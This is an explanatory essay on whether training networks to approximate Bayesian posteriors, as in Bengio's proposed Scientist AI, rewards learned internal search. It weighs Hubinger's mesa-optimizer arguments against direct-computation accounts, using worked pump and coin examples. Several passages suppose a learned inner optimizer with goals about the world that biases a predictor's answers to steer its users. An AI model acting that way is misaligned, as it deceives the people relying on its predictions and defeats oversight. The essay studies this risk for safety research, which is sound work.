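# Whether training a network to approximate Bayesian posteriors rewards internal search and planning

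## Posteriors, amortized inference and what counts as internal search

Bayesian inference starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a probability, and revises those probabilities in light of data. On problems of realistic size this takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so over the past decade researchers have trained neural networks to bypass it. The network takes in the data and a question and returns a probability straight away.

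The network might compute that probability using shortcuts that training has stored in its weights, or it might generate possible explanations and compare them, much as a chess program compares moves. If training rewards this kind of search, the ranking method matters because the network could rank explanations by something other than accuracy. This question is most relevant to Scientist AI, a system proposed by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The team expects it to be safe because it predicts and has no goals.

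### Bayes' rule in a small case

Suppose a factory pump fails. Past repairs point to three faults: a blocked filter in half of all failures, a worn bearing in a quarter and a bad sensor in the remaining quarter. These are the prior probabilities. The mechanic then hears a grinding noise, which accompanies 10% of filter failures, 40% of bearing failures and 20% of sensor failures. Each of those percentages is a likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total over all hypotheses:

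P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the noise | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Worn bearing | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Bad sensor | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.2, the overall probability of hearing the noise. Dividing each product by 0.2 gives the last column, which sums to 1. This column is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

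Usually the mechanic wants to answer another question, such as whether the pump will restart after a reset. Suppose the chance is 0.8 with a blocked filter, 0.2 with a worn bearing and 0.6 with a bad sensor. The posterior predictive averages these chances, weighting each by the posterior probability of its fault, which gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. A mechanic who considered only the most likely fault would have said 0.2. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this averaging helps with safety. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the average still reflects the possible harm, while an arbitrary choice between them may miss it.

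The sum in the denominator is hard to compute because it has to include every hypothesis, and leaving any out inflates the probabilities of the rest. If a hypothesis specifies whether each of many components is working or faulty, ten components give 1,024 combinations, fifty give about 10¹⁵ and a hundred give about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need some forty trillion years to get through the combinations for a hundred components. Bengio and colleagues make the same point with wet grass. The probability that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass depends on every other way the grass could have become wet, including sprinklers.

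Some problems have enough structure that the enumeration isn't needed. Gaussian processes, a standard family of models for smooth curves, have an exact formula for the posterior predictive. For most other problems, statisticians approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the hypotheses and spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk needs only ratios between hypotheses, so the unmanageable sum cancels. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Both methods are slow because, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains, the whole procedure has to be repeated for every new dataset.

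### Paying for inference in advance

Amortized inference moves most of that computation into training. Engineers train a network once, which takes a lot of computation, and each later query takes only one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output with a number of steps fixed by its depth. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large expense over the years in which it uses the asset. Physicists and statisticians first turned to such methods when they had a simulator of some process but could not write down its likelihood. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), they now also use them where older methods would work, because each answer takes so little computation. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes a software library that never evaluates a prior or a likelihood and needs only the ability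 to draw simulated cases.

Amortization can be partial. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes some networks that output the posterior directly, often within milliseconds, and others that learn only the likelihood or a ratio of likelihoods. An MCMC routine then uses what the second kind has learned, running afresh for each observation. This routine explores hypotheses in ordinary code that anyone can inspect. A network that outputs the posterior directly leaves no such record, and any exploration would have to happen in its activations.

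*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the clearest recipe for the direct kind, the prior-data fitted network, or PFN. A PFN is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and its training repeats one loop. A program draws a task from the prior, generates a small dataset from that task and hides some of the labels. The network receives the rest of the dataset and gives probabilities for the hidden labels. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true ones. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the program draws another task.

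The network can approximate a posterior even though no step in this loop calculates one, because the frequencies in the simulated data already reflect Bayes' rule. In the pump example, a thousand simulated failures will include about 500 filter faults, 250 bearing faults and 250 sensor faults. Of these, about 50, 100 and 50 will cause grinding. Half of the 200 grinding pumps have worn bearings, so a network that must predict the fault from "grinding" does best by assigning worn bearings a probability of 0.5.

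Müller and colleagues compared the network with the exact answer on Gaussian processes, and its predictions were almost indistinguishable from it. They also tried a harder version in which the smoothness of the underlying curves was unknown and no exact formula exists. There the PFN came closer to the true predictive distribution than either of two standard methods, while running more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, an MCMC sampler. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, report that PFN-based models are now widely used for prediction on tables of data.

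### Why the loss points to the posterior predictive

The betting argument holds in general, and the proof is short. Fix one dataset and one question. Let p(y) be the posterior predictive probability of answer y, and q(y) the probability that the network assigns to it. Since the training cases come from the prior, answer y turns up in this situation with frequency p(y), and the network's expected loss is

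L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

Subtract the loss of an ideal network that outputs p itself:

L(q) − L(p) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It cannot be negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) gives Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0, and flipping the sign gives the result. The loss is therefore lowest only when q equals p for every answer. For the pump, a network that answers 0.45 has an expected loss of 0.688 (in natural logarithms), and one that answers 0.2 has 0.847.

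Müller and colleagues prove the same for the average over all datasets, provided some setting of the weights can express the exact predictive distribution. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) adds that training must also reach that setting, and treats both conditions as open questions for real architectures. Where they roughly hold, the network adjusts to each new dataset through its activations alone, with its weights unchanged, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) points out.

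The mathematics determines the ideal output but not how the network computes it. A stored table, a formula and a search through candidate faults would all receive the same loss if they returned 0.45. Which of these a real network learns depends on two things the derivation doesn't cover: what fits into the network's layers and what gradient descent can find.

### The Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues set out the first full version of Scientist AI in 2025. It combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that explain the data, each made of statements linked by cause and effect, and weights them by their posterior probability. The inference machine, which is an inference network in the sense above, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. The world model can supply unlimited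 synthetic cases for training the inference machine. Describing how a world works can be far simpler than answering questions about it. In Go, their example, the rules fit on a page of code, but strong play takes a large network. The plan is therefore to learn the short description from real data and use computing power to learn to answer the questions.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) adds detail to the design and renames the question-answering part the Predictor. Its training data separate facts, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, from communication acts, such as "this author claimed x in 2025". The truth of x is then a hidden variable that the Predictor estimates. This separation is meant to stop the network from imitating what people say. The training objective must have the posterior as its only minimum. Training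 must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal may depend on what the network's deployed predictions cause in the world. The paper uses these and further assumptions to derive a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

A single forward pass will sometimes be too crude. For such queries, the design adds the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true, the system samples truth values accordingly, and the final answer is an average over several samples. In the 2025 paper's example, the probability that a conjecture holds is easier to judge with a good proof sketch than from the axioms alone. The paper compares this extra computation at run time to the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo and to the written reasoning of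 recent language models.

The Explainer thus makes some search visible as readable statements. This does not show what happens inside either network, including how the Explainer, itself a trained model, chooses which statements to propose. Much of the design exists only as a set of requirements. Bengio and colleagues give no finished algorithm for sorting facts from communication acts. In late July, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit developing the system, said it would use computing resources donated by the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

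### Search, refinement and planning

Whether a trained network "searches" depends on how we define search. The earlier network, which receives a report of a grinding pump and must output the probability of a restart, is an example.

Direct computation runs from input to answer through a fixed series of operations, without comparing alternatives. For example, the weights turn "grinding" into 0.45. Iterative refinement holds one estimate and improves it repeatedly. The estimate might start at 0.6, the right answer before hearing the noise, and move through 0.5 towards 0.45 over successive layers. In internal search, the network represents several candidates separately, such as the filter, the bearing and the sensor, scores each one, and then selects among them or weights them. The small table above is a trivial search in this sense, because it can list every candidate. With 10³⁰ combinations,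 a network would first have to find the few worth scoring. Planning is search over sequences of steps, judged by their outcomes, such as which test to run first and which to run next if the first finds no fault. The steps can also be reasoning steps, as in a search for a proof.

A search's scoring criterion is the quantity it uses to rank or weight candidates. An ideal Bayesian would use prior times likelihood. A learned search may use a proxy, a score that tracks posterior accuracy throughout training but isn't identical to it. In one toy example, a maze-running program is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. A program that seeks red things would get full reward until the doors were changed to blue.

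*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained model that meets this description is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as opposed to "meta"), and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm and its designer did the optimizing. The definition concerns only a system's structure, so excellent predictions do not show that a network searches.

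The boundary of what counts as internal search is not sharp. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as optimization, although it improves a single set of weights step by step. On their account, a network that refined a single estimate by gradient descent on an explicit internal score would therefore be a mesa-optimizer, even if it never compared separate candidates. A network that weights all its candidates without selecting one is a doubtful case. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to establish whether a given model is one.

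A scoring criterion also differs from a goal about the world. The score "prior times likelihood" ranks explanations of the grinding noise within one query and includes no preference about whether the pump restarts. A goal about the world ranks outcomes outside the computation, so a system with one might bias its answer to get the mechanic to replace the pump. The term "mesa-objective" covers both, so evidence of a mesa-optimizer inside a predictor would not show which one it has.

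The Scientist AI papers use preference to define goal-directedness. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that a classifier trained on log loss has no such preference, but that one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. The second example is debatable, because having a skewed score is a long way from wanting something to happen. Much of the disagreement about predictors concerns how far apart the two are, and whether training could take a network from one to the other.

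Four positions have taken shape. Some of them are compatible, since a network could search internally and still have no goal beyond the query.

- Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more varied the tasks, the more training favours a model that searches at run time over one that stores a tuned response for each case.
- Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, hold that training can turn inference into regression, in which the network tracks the few summary numbers that matter and maps them directly to an answer.
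- Bengio and colleagues hold that when training only pulls a network towards the posterior on fixed data, nothing in it favours a goal about the world, whatever computation the network performs.
- Other alignment researchers reply that hard predictions require metareasoning, which means deciding which computations are worth performing, and that such decisions are already choices of means to an end.

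## The case that large hypothesis spaces reward learned search

Very few of the policies a network could follow perform well. Hubinger and colleagues call the work of finding a good one optimization power and measure it in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. If each of ten components can be working or faulty, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and picking out one takes ten bits. With a hundred components, it takes a hundred bits. They hypothesize that guaranteeing a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the weights, or the trained network can supply them by searching when it receives a query.

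They don't expect networks to learn search for every task. Tic-tac-toe can be played perfectly with simple rules, so a search would add nothing. Developers also use far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favours tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb. The exceptions they have in mind are games such as Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written. To play as well without that code, a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search of its own.

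The case for learned search combines three arguments that are easy to confuse: a search can adapt to cases that training never covered, a short search procedure can replace a long table of answers, and varied tasks make a general procedure worth the resources it needs.

### Adapting to unseen cases

A heuristic has to work across all cases because training fixes it before anyone knows which one will come up, whereas a search only has to solve the case at hand. A network that searches can adjust to a new case at once, without the further training that a network relying on heuristics would need.

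Suppose the mechanic's network has seen many pumps that grind and many that trip the circuit breaker, but none that do both. A table of stored answers has no entry for this combination. A network that represents the three faults separately can still get the case right by combining the likelihoods it learned for each symptom. Say the breaker trips in 20% of filter failures, 50% of bearing failures and 80% of sensor failures, and that the two symptoms are independent for any given fault. Multiplying the earlier products of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 by these figures gives 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04. The posterior is 10% for the filter, 50% for the bearing and 40% for the sensor.

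This argument comes closest to supporting search itself, because the answer comes from comparing candidates against the evidence. With only three candidate faults, though, the comparison is a short formula that a few layers could evaluate all at once. Search becomes a distinct strategy only when there are too many candidates to list.

Even a hard task with many branching possibilities may not be enough to produce learned search. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time did not search internally. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a group of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He suspected they relied mostly on heuristics, with little search, but stressed that nobody could look inside such models well enough to know.

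### Replacing a long table with a short procedure

A route through a large maze takes a long list of turns to describe, but a program that can solve any maze is short. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if training favours short descriptions, it might therefore produce a general maze solver even when the training data contain only one maze. The saving depends on structure in the task, so a classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress.

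Inference seems to suit this argument unusually well, because the shortest general procedure for computing a posterior is a search that applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis in turn. The search takes only a few lines of code, whereas no computer could store a table of answers for every combination of a hundred components. But the search would take trillions of years to run, so a network can't use it as it stands. The network needs a procedure that is compact and fast, and such a procedure need not search. Gaussian elimination, for example, is a short program that solves any system of linear equations without trying candidate solutions.

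It is also unclear how strongly training favours short descriptions. A network has the same number of weights whatever algorithm they encode. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that the compression argument is much weaker for modern deep learning, which fixes the amount of computation and does not optimize strongly for short programs. Hubinger and colleagues concede that gradient descent lacks one source of pressure towards compactness that evolution has. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. They still expect some pull towards compact solutions, because networks tend to fit simple functions and because a network that is small for its task must use its weights economically.

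The compression argument thus supports compact algorithms in general, and search only on problems where the most compact algorithm the network has enough compute to run is a search algorithm.

### Spreading training over many kinds of task

Hubinger and colleagues make the argument from diversity with a toy model. There are N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits. Building an internal optimizer that can apply x bits to any task costs f(x), and the remaining P − f(x) goes into tuning, which the N kinds of task have to share. The total optimization power available for each task is

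(P − f(x))/N + x

The model doesn't divide x by N, because the optimizer can apply its full power to whichever task comes up. Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified, but if P = 100 and f(x) = x², each additional bit of search power uses more of the budget than the last. The derivative with respect to x is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. An optimizer of that size uses N²/4, which exhausts the budget at N = 20. For larger N, x stays at 10.

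| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Cost of optimizer | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search adds almost nothing when there is one kind of task, but it raises the total from one bit to ten when there are a hundred. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, whose responses had to be simple because evolution tuned them directly, with animals, which can use their nervous systems to work out a response on the spot.

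They acknowledge that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and its results depend heavily on them. For example, if the budget P is 10,000 and N is 20, the best x is still 10, but tuning now supplies 495 bits per task. Search is part of the best solution but contributes only 2% of the total.

Choosing x² also means that the first bit of search power takes up little of the budget. A real search may need several working parts before it helps at all, since proposing candidates is useless without some way to score them. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may never assemble a mechanism that helps only when most of it is in place. Suppose any search at all uses a fixed 50 units of the budget on top of x². The best solution then contains no search up to N = 14, and at N = 15 it uses the whole budget for search.

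Another assumption is that tuning for one kind of task doesn't help with the others. If a tenth of all tuning helped with every task, the best x would never exceed 5, however many kinds of task there were. Tuning for related problems often overlaps this much, and heuristics that work across all of them reduce the need for search.

The most doubtful assumption is that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend it by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same across tasks, although they accept that f will vary somewhat. But efficient search relies on knowledge of the particular problem. A good route finder and a good theorem prover share little beyond a general outline, so a network that needed both would have to learn two sets of methods for proposing and judging candidates. If f instead grew in proportion to N, as Nx², the best x would be 0.5 whether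 there was one kind of task or a hundred, so greater task diversity would not push training towards search.

N is hard to determine because two mazes might count as one kind of task or two, depending on whether we compare their rules or their walls. The computation available at run time also limits x, and this limit may be low in a forward pass of fixed depth.

Experiments with small transformers offer some support for the role of diversity. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, which appeared in 2023, trained transformers on regression problems from a fixed pool of tasks, varying the size of the pool while keeping the total number of training sequences the same. With up to about 64 tasks, the network predicted like a Bayesian who knows that only the tasks in the pool can occur, and it could not solve new ones. With much larger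 pools, it learned a general method that solved new tasks, even though memorizing the pool perfectly would have given a lower loss on its training distribution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift across several settings, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that it persists when the training tasks have structure.

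The shift from memorization to generalization seems to depend more on learning speed than on capacity. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, traced it in a small transformer to two subcircuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Which one dominated was explained by how fast each learned relative to the other, not by limited capacity. This counts against compression as the cause, at least in their setting. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that memorization slows as the number of tasks grows, while the generalizing circuit forms at about the same rate regardless. This roughly corresponds to the assumption that f does not depend on N. The paper also identifies a second threshold, probably due to capacity, which limits how many distinct tasks the network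 can encode and reliably retrieve.

These results show that diversity favours a general procedure, but whether that procedure has to search depends on the problem. Linear regression with normally distributed coefficients and noise, for example, has an exact formula for the posterior, so its posterior can be computed without search. The toy model doesn't distinguish search from such a formula, because x could equally stand for the power of a formula that the network applies at run time.

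### Queries about anything

An inference network of the kind that Bengio and colleagues propose looks like the extreme case of task diversity. Users could ask the Predictor about any true-or-false statement they can express in natural language, including mathematics and code, and supply other statements as context. Even if only a hundred statements existed, each could be given as true, given as false or left out of the context. That makes 3¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, compared with about 10³⁰ ways for the hundred statements to be true or false. Training could sample only a tiny fraction of these contexts, so almost every query in use would be new.

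However, a new query is not necessarily a new kind of task. In the toy model, N counts tasks that need completely different policies, and the answer to every one of these queries is a posterior probability. N could arguably be 1, because Bayes' rule gives the answer to all of them, or enormous, because finding the relevant explanations for a medical question takes different knowledge from finding them for a theorem. The toy model leads to opposite conclusions in the two cases.

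The Go example helps show why a single rule may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues treat the rules of the game as the world model and optimal play as exact inference. The rules determine the best move in every position, but no computer can find it by following every possible game to the end. Similarly, the basic equations of physics are short, but using them to predict the properties of a large molecule takes computationally intensive simulations or large networks.

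This gap is relevant to internal search. If answering a question takes far more computation than stating the rules, and training can't do all of that computation in advance, the network has to do some of it when the query arrives.

Search need not happen inside the network. AlphaGo's networks suggested moves and evaluated positions, while hand-written code ran the tree search. The Explainer would give Scientist AI a similar division of labour, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in explicit search reduces the benefit of learning to search. The pressure to learn it would then be greatest when the Predictor has to answer a hard query alone, in one pass. But the Explainer is also a trained network, and it has to find a few useful statements among a vast number of useless ones, so some of the pressure may move there.

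A network could also use approximate theories instead of searching. Chemists rarely start from the equations of quantum mechanics. They use approximations that work for molecules, and biologists use coarser ones. Bengio and colleagues expect limited computation to push Scientist AI towards similar theories, which apply to a narrower domain but require less computation for inference. A network with a good approximation for each domain would have less to search for.

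The need to predict people is a separate reason to expect search. People plan, so a network that predicts a negotiator's next offer may have to work out what planning would lead the negotiator to do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about optimization in this way could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. This applies to Scientist AI, because its Predictor is supposed to forecast what agents will do, including when they plan or deceive. Bengio and colleagues accordingly list an emergent inner optimizer among the objections to their safety argument. They reply that a dangerous one would be rare, an argument that doesn't depend on ruling out inner optimizers altogether.

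### What a search has to know already

The main objection is that a search generalizes only if the network accurately represents the available options and their value. A chess program can handle positions nobody has played because it has exact rules for which moves are legal, where each one leads and who has won. An inference network instead has to learn which explanations are possible, how plausible each was beforehand and how well each accounts for the evidence.

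Suppose the factory buys a new model of pump in which cracked seals cause half of all failures, and the three old faults cause the other half in their usual proportions. A cracked seal produces grinding 80% of the time, and a pump with a cracked seal never restarts. After hearing grinding, the mechanic should assign 80% probability to a cracked seal and only 10% to the bearing, and the chance of a restart is 0.09. A network that searches over only the three old faults will still give the chance of a restart as 0.45. Even if it searches without error, its answer will be no better than one from a table of results for the old pumps.

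Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in training the network that generates theories. They compare it to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where altitude is the probability of a theory. The network may miss a good theory unless that theory resembles known ones. A search inside a forward pass would face the same problem with far less computation available. Scoring errors also matter, because a search that considers more candidates is more likely to find one that scores higher than it should.

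The strength of this objection depends on what is new about a query. When only the combination is new, as with the pump that both grinds and trips its breaker, a network can search using options and scores it has already learned. Formal proofs suit learned search because the rules of inference stay the same from one theorem to the next. A disease with an unknown cause suits it much less, since the correct explanation may not be among the candidates the network can generate.

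## The case that training can replace search with direct computation

Even a learned search relies on what training has stored. Ortega and colleagues argue instead that training can store something more useful, a rule for computing the probability directly from the evidence, so the trained network doesn't need to search.

### Averaging by counting

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. It lands heads 7 times in 10 flips. There are infinitely many hypotheses about the next flip, one for each θ, so nobody could write them out in a table like the one for the pump. The likelihood of a particular sequence with h heads and t tails is θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. Weighting each θ by this likelihood and averaging gives

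P(heads next) = ∫ θʰ⁺¹(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ / ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integral of θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so almost everything cancels:

P(heads next) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

For 7 heads and 3 tails, this is 8/12, or about 0.67. A network that counts heads and flips, then divides, would give the exact posterior predictive without representing any particular value of θ.

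The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning they keep everything in the data that is relevant to the hypotheses, so the order of the flips doesn't matter. A hundred flips have about 10³⁰ possible sequences but only 101 possible head counts, and under the uniform prior each count is equally likely. Training can easily include many examples of every count, even though it could never cover all the sequences.

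### Predictors as state machines

Ortega and colleagues generalize the coin example to any predictor that reads observations one at a time. At each step, the predictor combines the latest observation with its memory, then outputs a prediction and an updated memory. This makes it a state machine, a device that moves between states according to its inputs. The smallest machine for the coin has one state for each pair of heads and tails counts, so a head moves it from (7, 3) to (8, 3). Heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads, because both orders support the same predictions for every later flip.

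If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the network's predictions match the Bayesian ones, so its memory must contain a sufficient statistic of everything seen so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on coin flips and found that its memory had much the same layout as the ideal machine. They note that the loss does not reward the smallest machine, so a network may keep redundant states, and two training runs may produce different machines. They also note that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalizes.

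The theory doesn't specify how the network computes each step. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) splits the state machine into one function that updates the statistics and another that turns them into an output. The second function is a single division for the coin, but for another prior it could be a long search, and the agent would still be a state machine. The theory shows that direct computation is possible in some cases, but not that training generally produces it.

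Later work extends the theory to harder cases. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* proves that a predictor without memory cannot in general match the Bayesian average, however large it is. The paper also studies a coin whose bias changes at unknown moments. The hypotheses now include the possible ways of dividing the sequence into segments. One prior puts a change at the midpoint with probability ½, then treats each resulting half in the same way, and so on. For 256 flips, this allows about 2 × 10⁴⁵ divisions. An algorithm called partition tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, by applying one rule to each block of flips:

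P(block) = ½ P(block, if the bias never changes) + ½ P(left half) P(right half)

Repeatedly halving the sequence of flips produces only 511 blocks, and each new flip affects only the nine that contain it. A trained recurrent network predicted about as well as the algorithm that uses these blocks.

This example is better evidence for direct computation than the simple coin, because its hypothesis space is as large as those that seemed to need search. The rule compares two explanations for each block, which makes it a borderline case, but it never has to propose candidates. However, it works only because the prior has a convenient structure. Exact, efficient methods exist for certain priors over the changes, and deriving them took considerable ingenuity. The example doesn't show whether gradient descent can find similar shortcuts that nobody has yet derived.

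Engineers can also build the convenient structure into the network. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) approximates a posterior over a neural network's weights, which generally has no exact formula. For each hidden layer, a small trained network converts every data point into an artificial observation with its own noise level. The standard formula for Bayesian linear regression then gives a posterior over that layer's weights. The formula adds up one term per data point, much as the coin predictor adds to its counts, so the data can arrive in batches without changing the result. No step proposes several sets of weights and picks the best. But the designers supplied the formula here, and training only had to learn how to produce its inputs.

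### What fits in one forward pass

Even where no convenient formula exists, the limits of a forward pass may discourage search. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasts amortized methods with direct optimization, which computes a new solution for each case. Direct optimizers typically need many iterations, and tree search also needs branching. Millidge argues that a powerful direct optimizer is hard to implement in a forward pass because the pass has a fixed length and no loops.

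The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps, each consisting of 100 million multiplications and additions. If scoring one combination of a hundred components, each working or faulty, takes a million of these operations, the network could score 5,000 of the 10³⁰ combinations if it did nothing else. Finding the right one takes 100 bits of optimization power, and choosing among 5,000 candidates supplies about 12 of them. Heuristics would have to supply the other 88 by proposing good candidates. A network a million times larger would still get only about 32 bits from search.

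This calculation assumes that the network scores complete combinations one by one. A more efficient search could score partial explanations and discard many combinations at once, such as all those in which the motor is working. But each round depends on the one before, so if a round takes five steps, the network can complete ten rounds. The limit on depth therefore restricts a long chain of dependent choices much more than a broad comparison that a wide layer can make in parallel.

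Candidates also take up computation and memory that the network could use for a better direct rule. The essay concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than many alignment researchers believe. It makes an exception for tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities that a direct rule could exploit.

### The argument from running time

Hubinger and colleagues, who made the case for learned search, accept a version of this argument. They hypothesize that a penalty on running time disfavours mesa-optimizers because it favours heuristics worked out in advance. They also offer a speculative conjecture that, for any given problem, neither the logic circuit with the fewest gates nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer.

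A forward pass has a time limit but no reward for finishing early, so the limit doesn't discourage a short search that fits within the network's layers. Hubinger and colleagues add that the limit loosens when a system can save intermediate results and return to them. Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to carry no memory between queries, which would prevent it from saving results from one query to the next. Within a query, though, the Explainer's statements can pass results from one forward pass to another. Millidge notes that an optimizer could form across linked passes even if none fits inside a single pass.

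Later in 2019, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even a strict time penalty would not reliably prevent search. Suppose every task comes with its own training data, such as a set of labelled images and a new image to classify. A lookup table must grow with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time on each. With enough tasks, the fastest program learns when it runs. If the fastest way to learn is to search through possible models, the time penalty selects for search. One commenter replied that the fastest program would use very good heuristics, since hard-coding the result of a search is faster than running it.

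The reply works best when there are few enough tasks for the program to store their results. An inference network faces the kind of task Hubinger describes, because each query can include new data. But the coin predictor also learns from new data every time it runs, by adding to two counts. Hubinger's conclusion also depends on the premise that the fastest learner is a search algorithm, which is weakest where a small sufficient statistic exists.

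### When heuristics are good enough

Training minimizes average loss, so if a heuristic works on nearly all training queries, a better method can lower the loss only slightly. Suppose one query in 10,000 needs a search, and on those queries the network answers 0.5 when the ideal predictor would be almost certain. This adds about 0.69 to the loss on each of those queries but only 0.00007 to the average. Lowering the loss on every other query by 0.0001 would reduce the average more than learning to search would. A long training run might still pick up such a small gain if it can build the search through small improvements.

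This supports the claim that heuristics suffice for a low training loss. It gives less reason to expect accurate answers to hard queries, because the same calculation shows that training does little to correct errors on them.

### Problems without a small summary

The coin is an unusually favourable case. Koopman, Pitman and Darmois proved that, for independent observations and under certain regularity conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic that stays the same size as data accumulate. These families include the distributions for coin flips and the normal distribution.

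If a gauge measures a fixed pressure θ with normal errors of known spread, an exact predictor needs only the number of readings and their sum. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large ones, the likelihood is a product of terms of the form 1 / (1 + (x − θ)²), one for each reading x. Different sets of readings give differently shaped functions of θ, so an exact predictor has to keep every reading.

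Even without the small summary, a network may not need search. A transformer keeps the whole dataset in its input, and with only one unknown it could evaluate the likelihood at a few hundred values of θ in parallel and take the average. Serious difficulty arises when many unknowns interact. Ortega and colleagues note that in the worst case, when no two histories are equivalent, the number of mappings the network must learn grows exponentially with the length of the history. A hundred flips would then require about 10³⁰ mappings instead of 101, and amortization would have to exploit some other structure.

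A defender can answer that the summary need only be approximate. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes a common design that trains two networks together. One compresses datasets of any size into a fixed number of approximately sufficient statistics, and the other turns these into a posterior. Such summaries can be good even when no exact summary of fixed size exists. For example, with many Cauchy readings, the median alone retains about 81% of the information about the pressure. The answer is less convincing when a small change in the data can reverse the conclusion, as in problems built on hidden parities.

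### Rare queries

Heuristics are most likely to fail on queries unlike those in training. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare a single forward pass to fast, intuitive human thinking and call it potentially incoherent and brittle outside its training distribution. They also conclude that confident mistakes, such as giving a probability above 95% when the true posterior is below 90%, become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries in use. After any finite amount of training, some rare queries may still get overconfident answers, possibly including the unusual scientific questions that people most want the system to answer.

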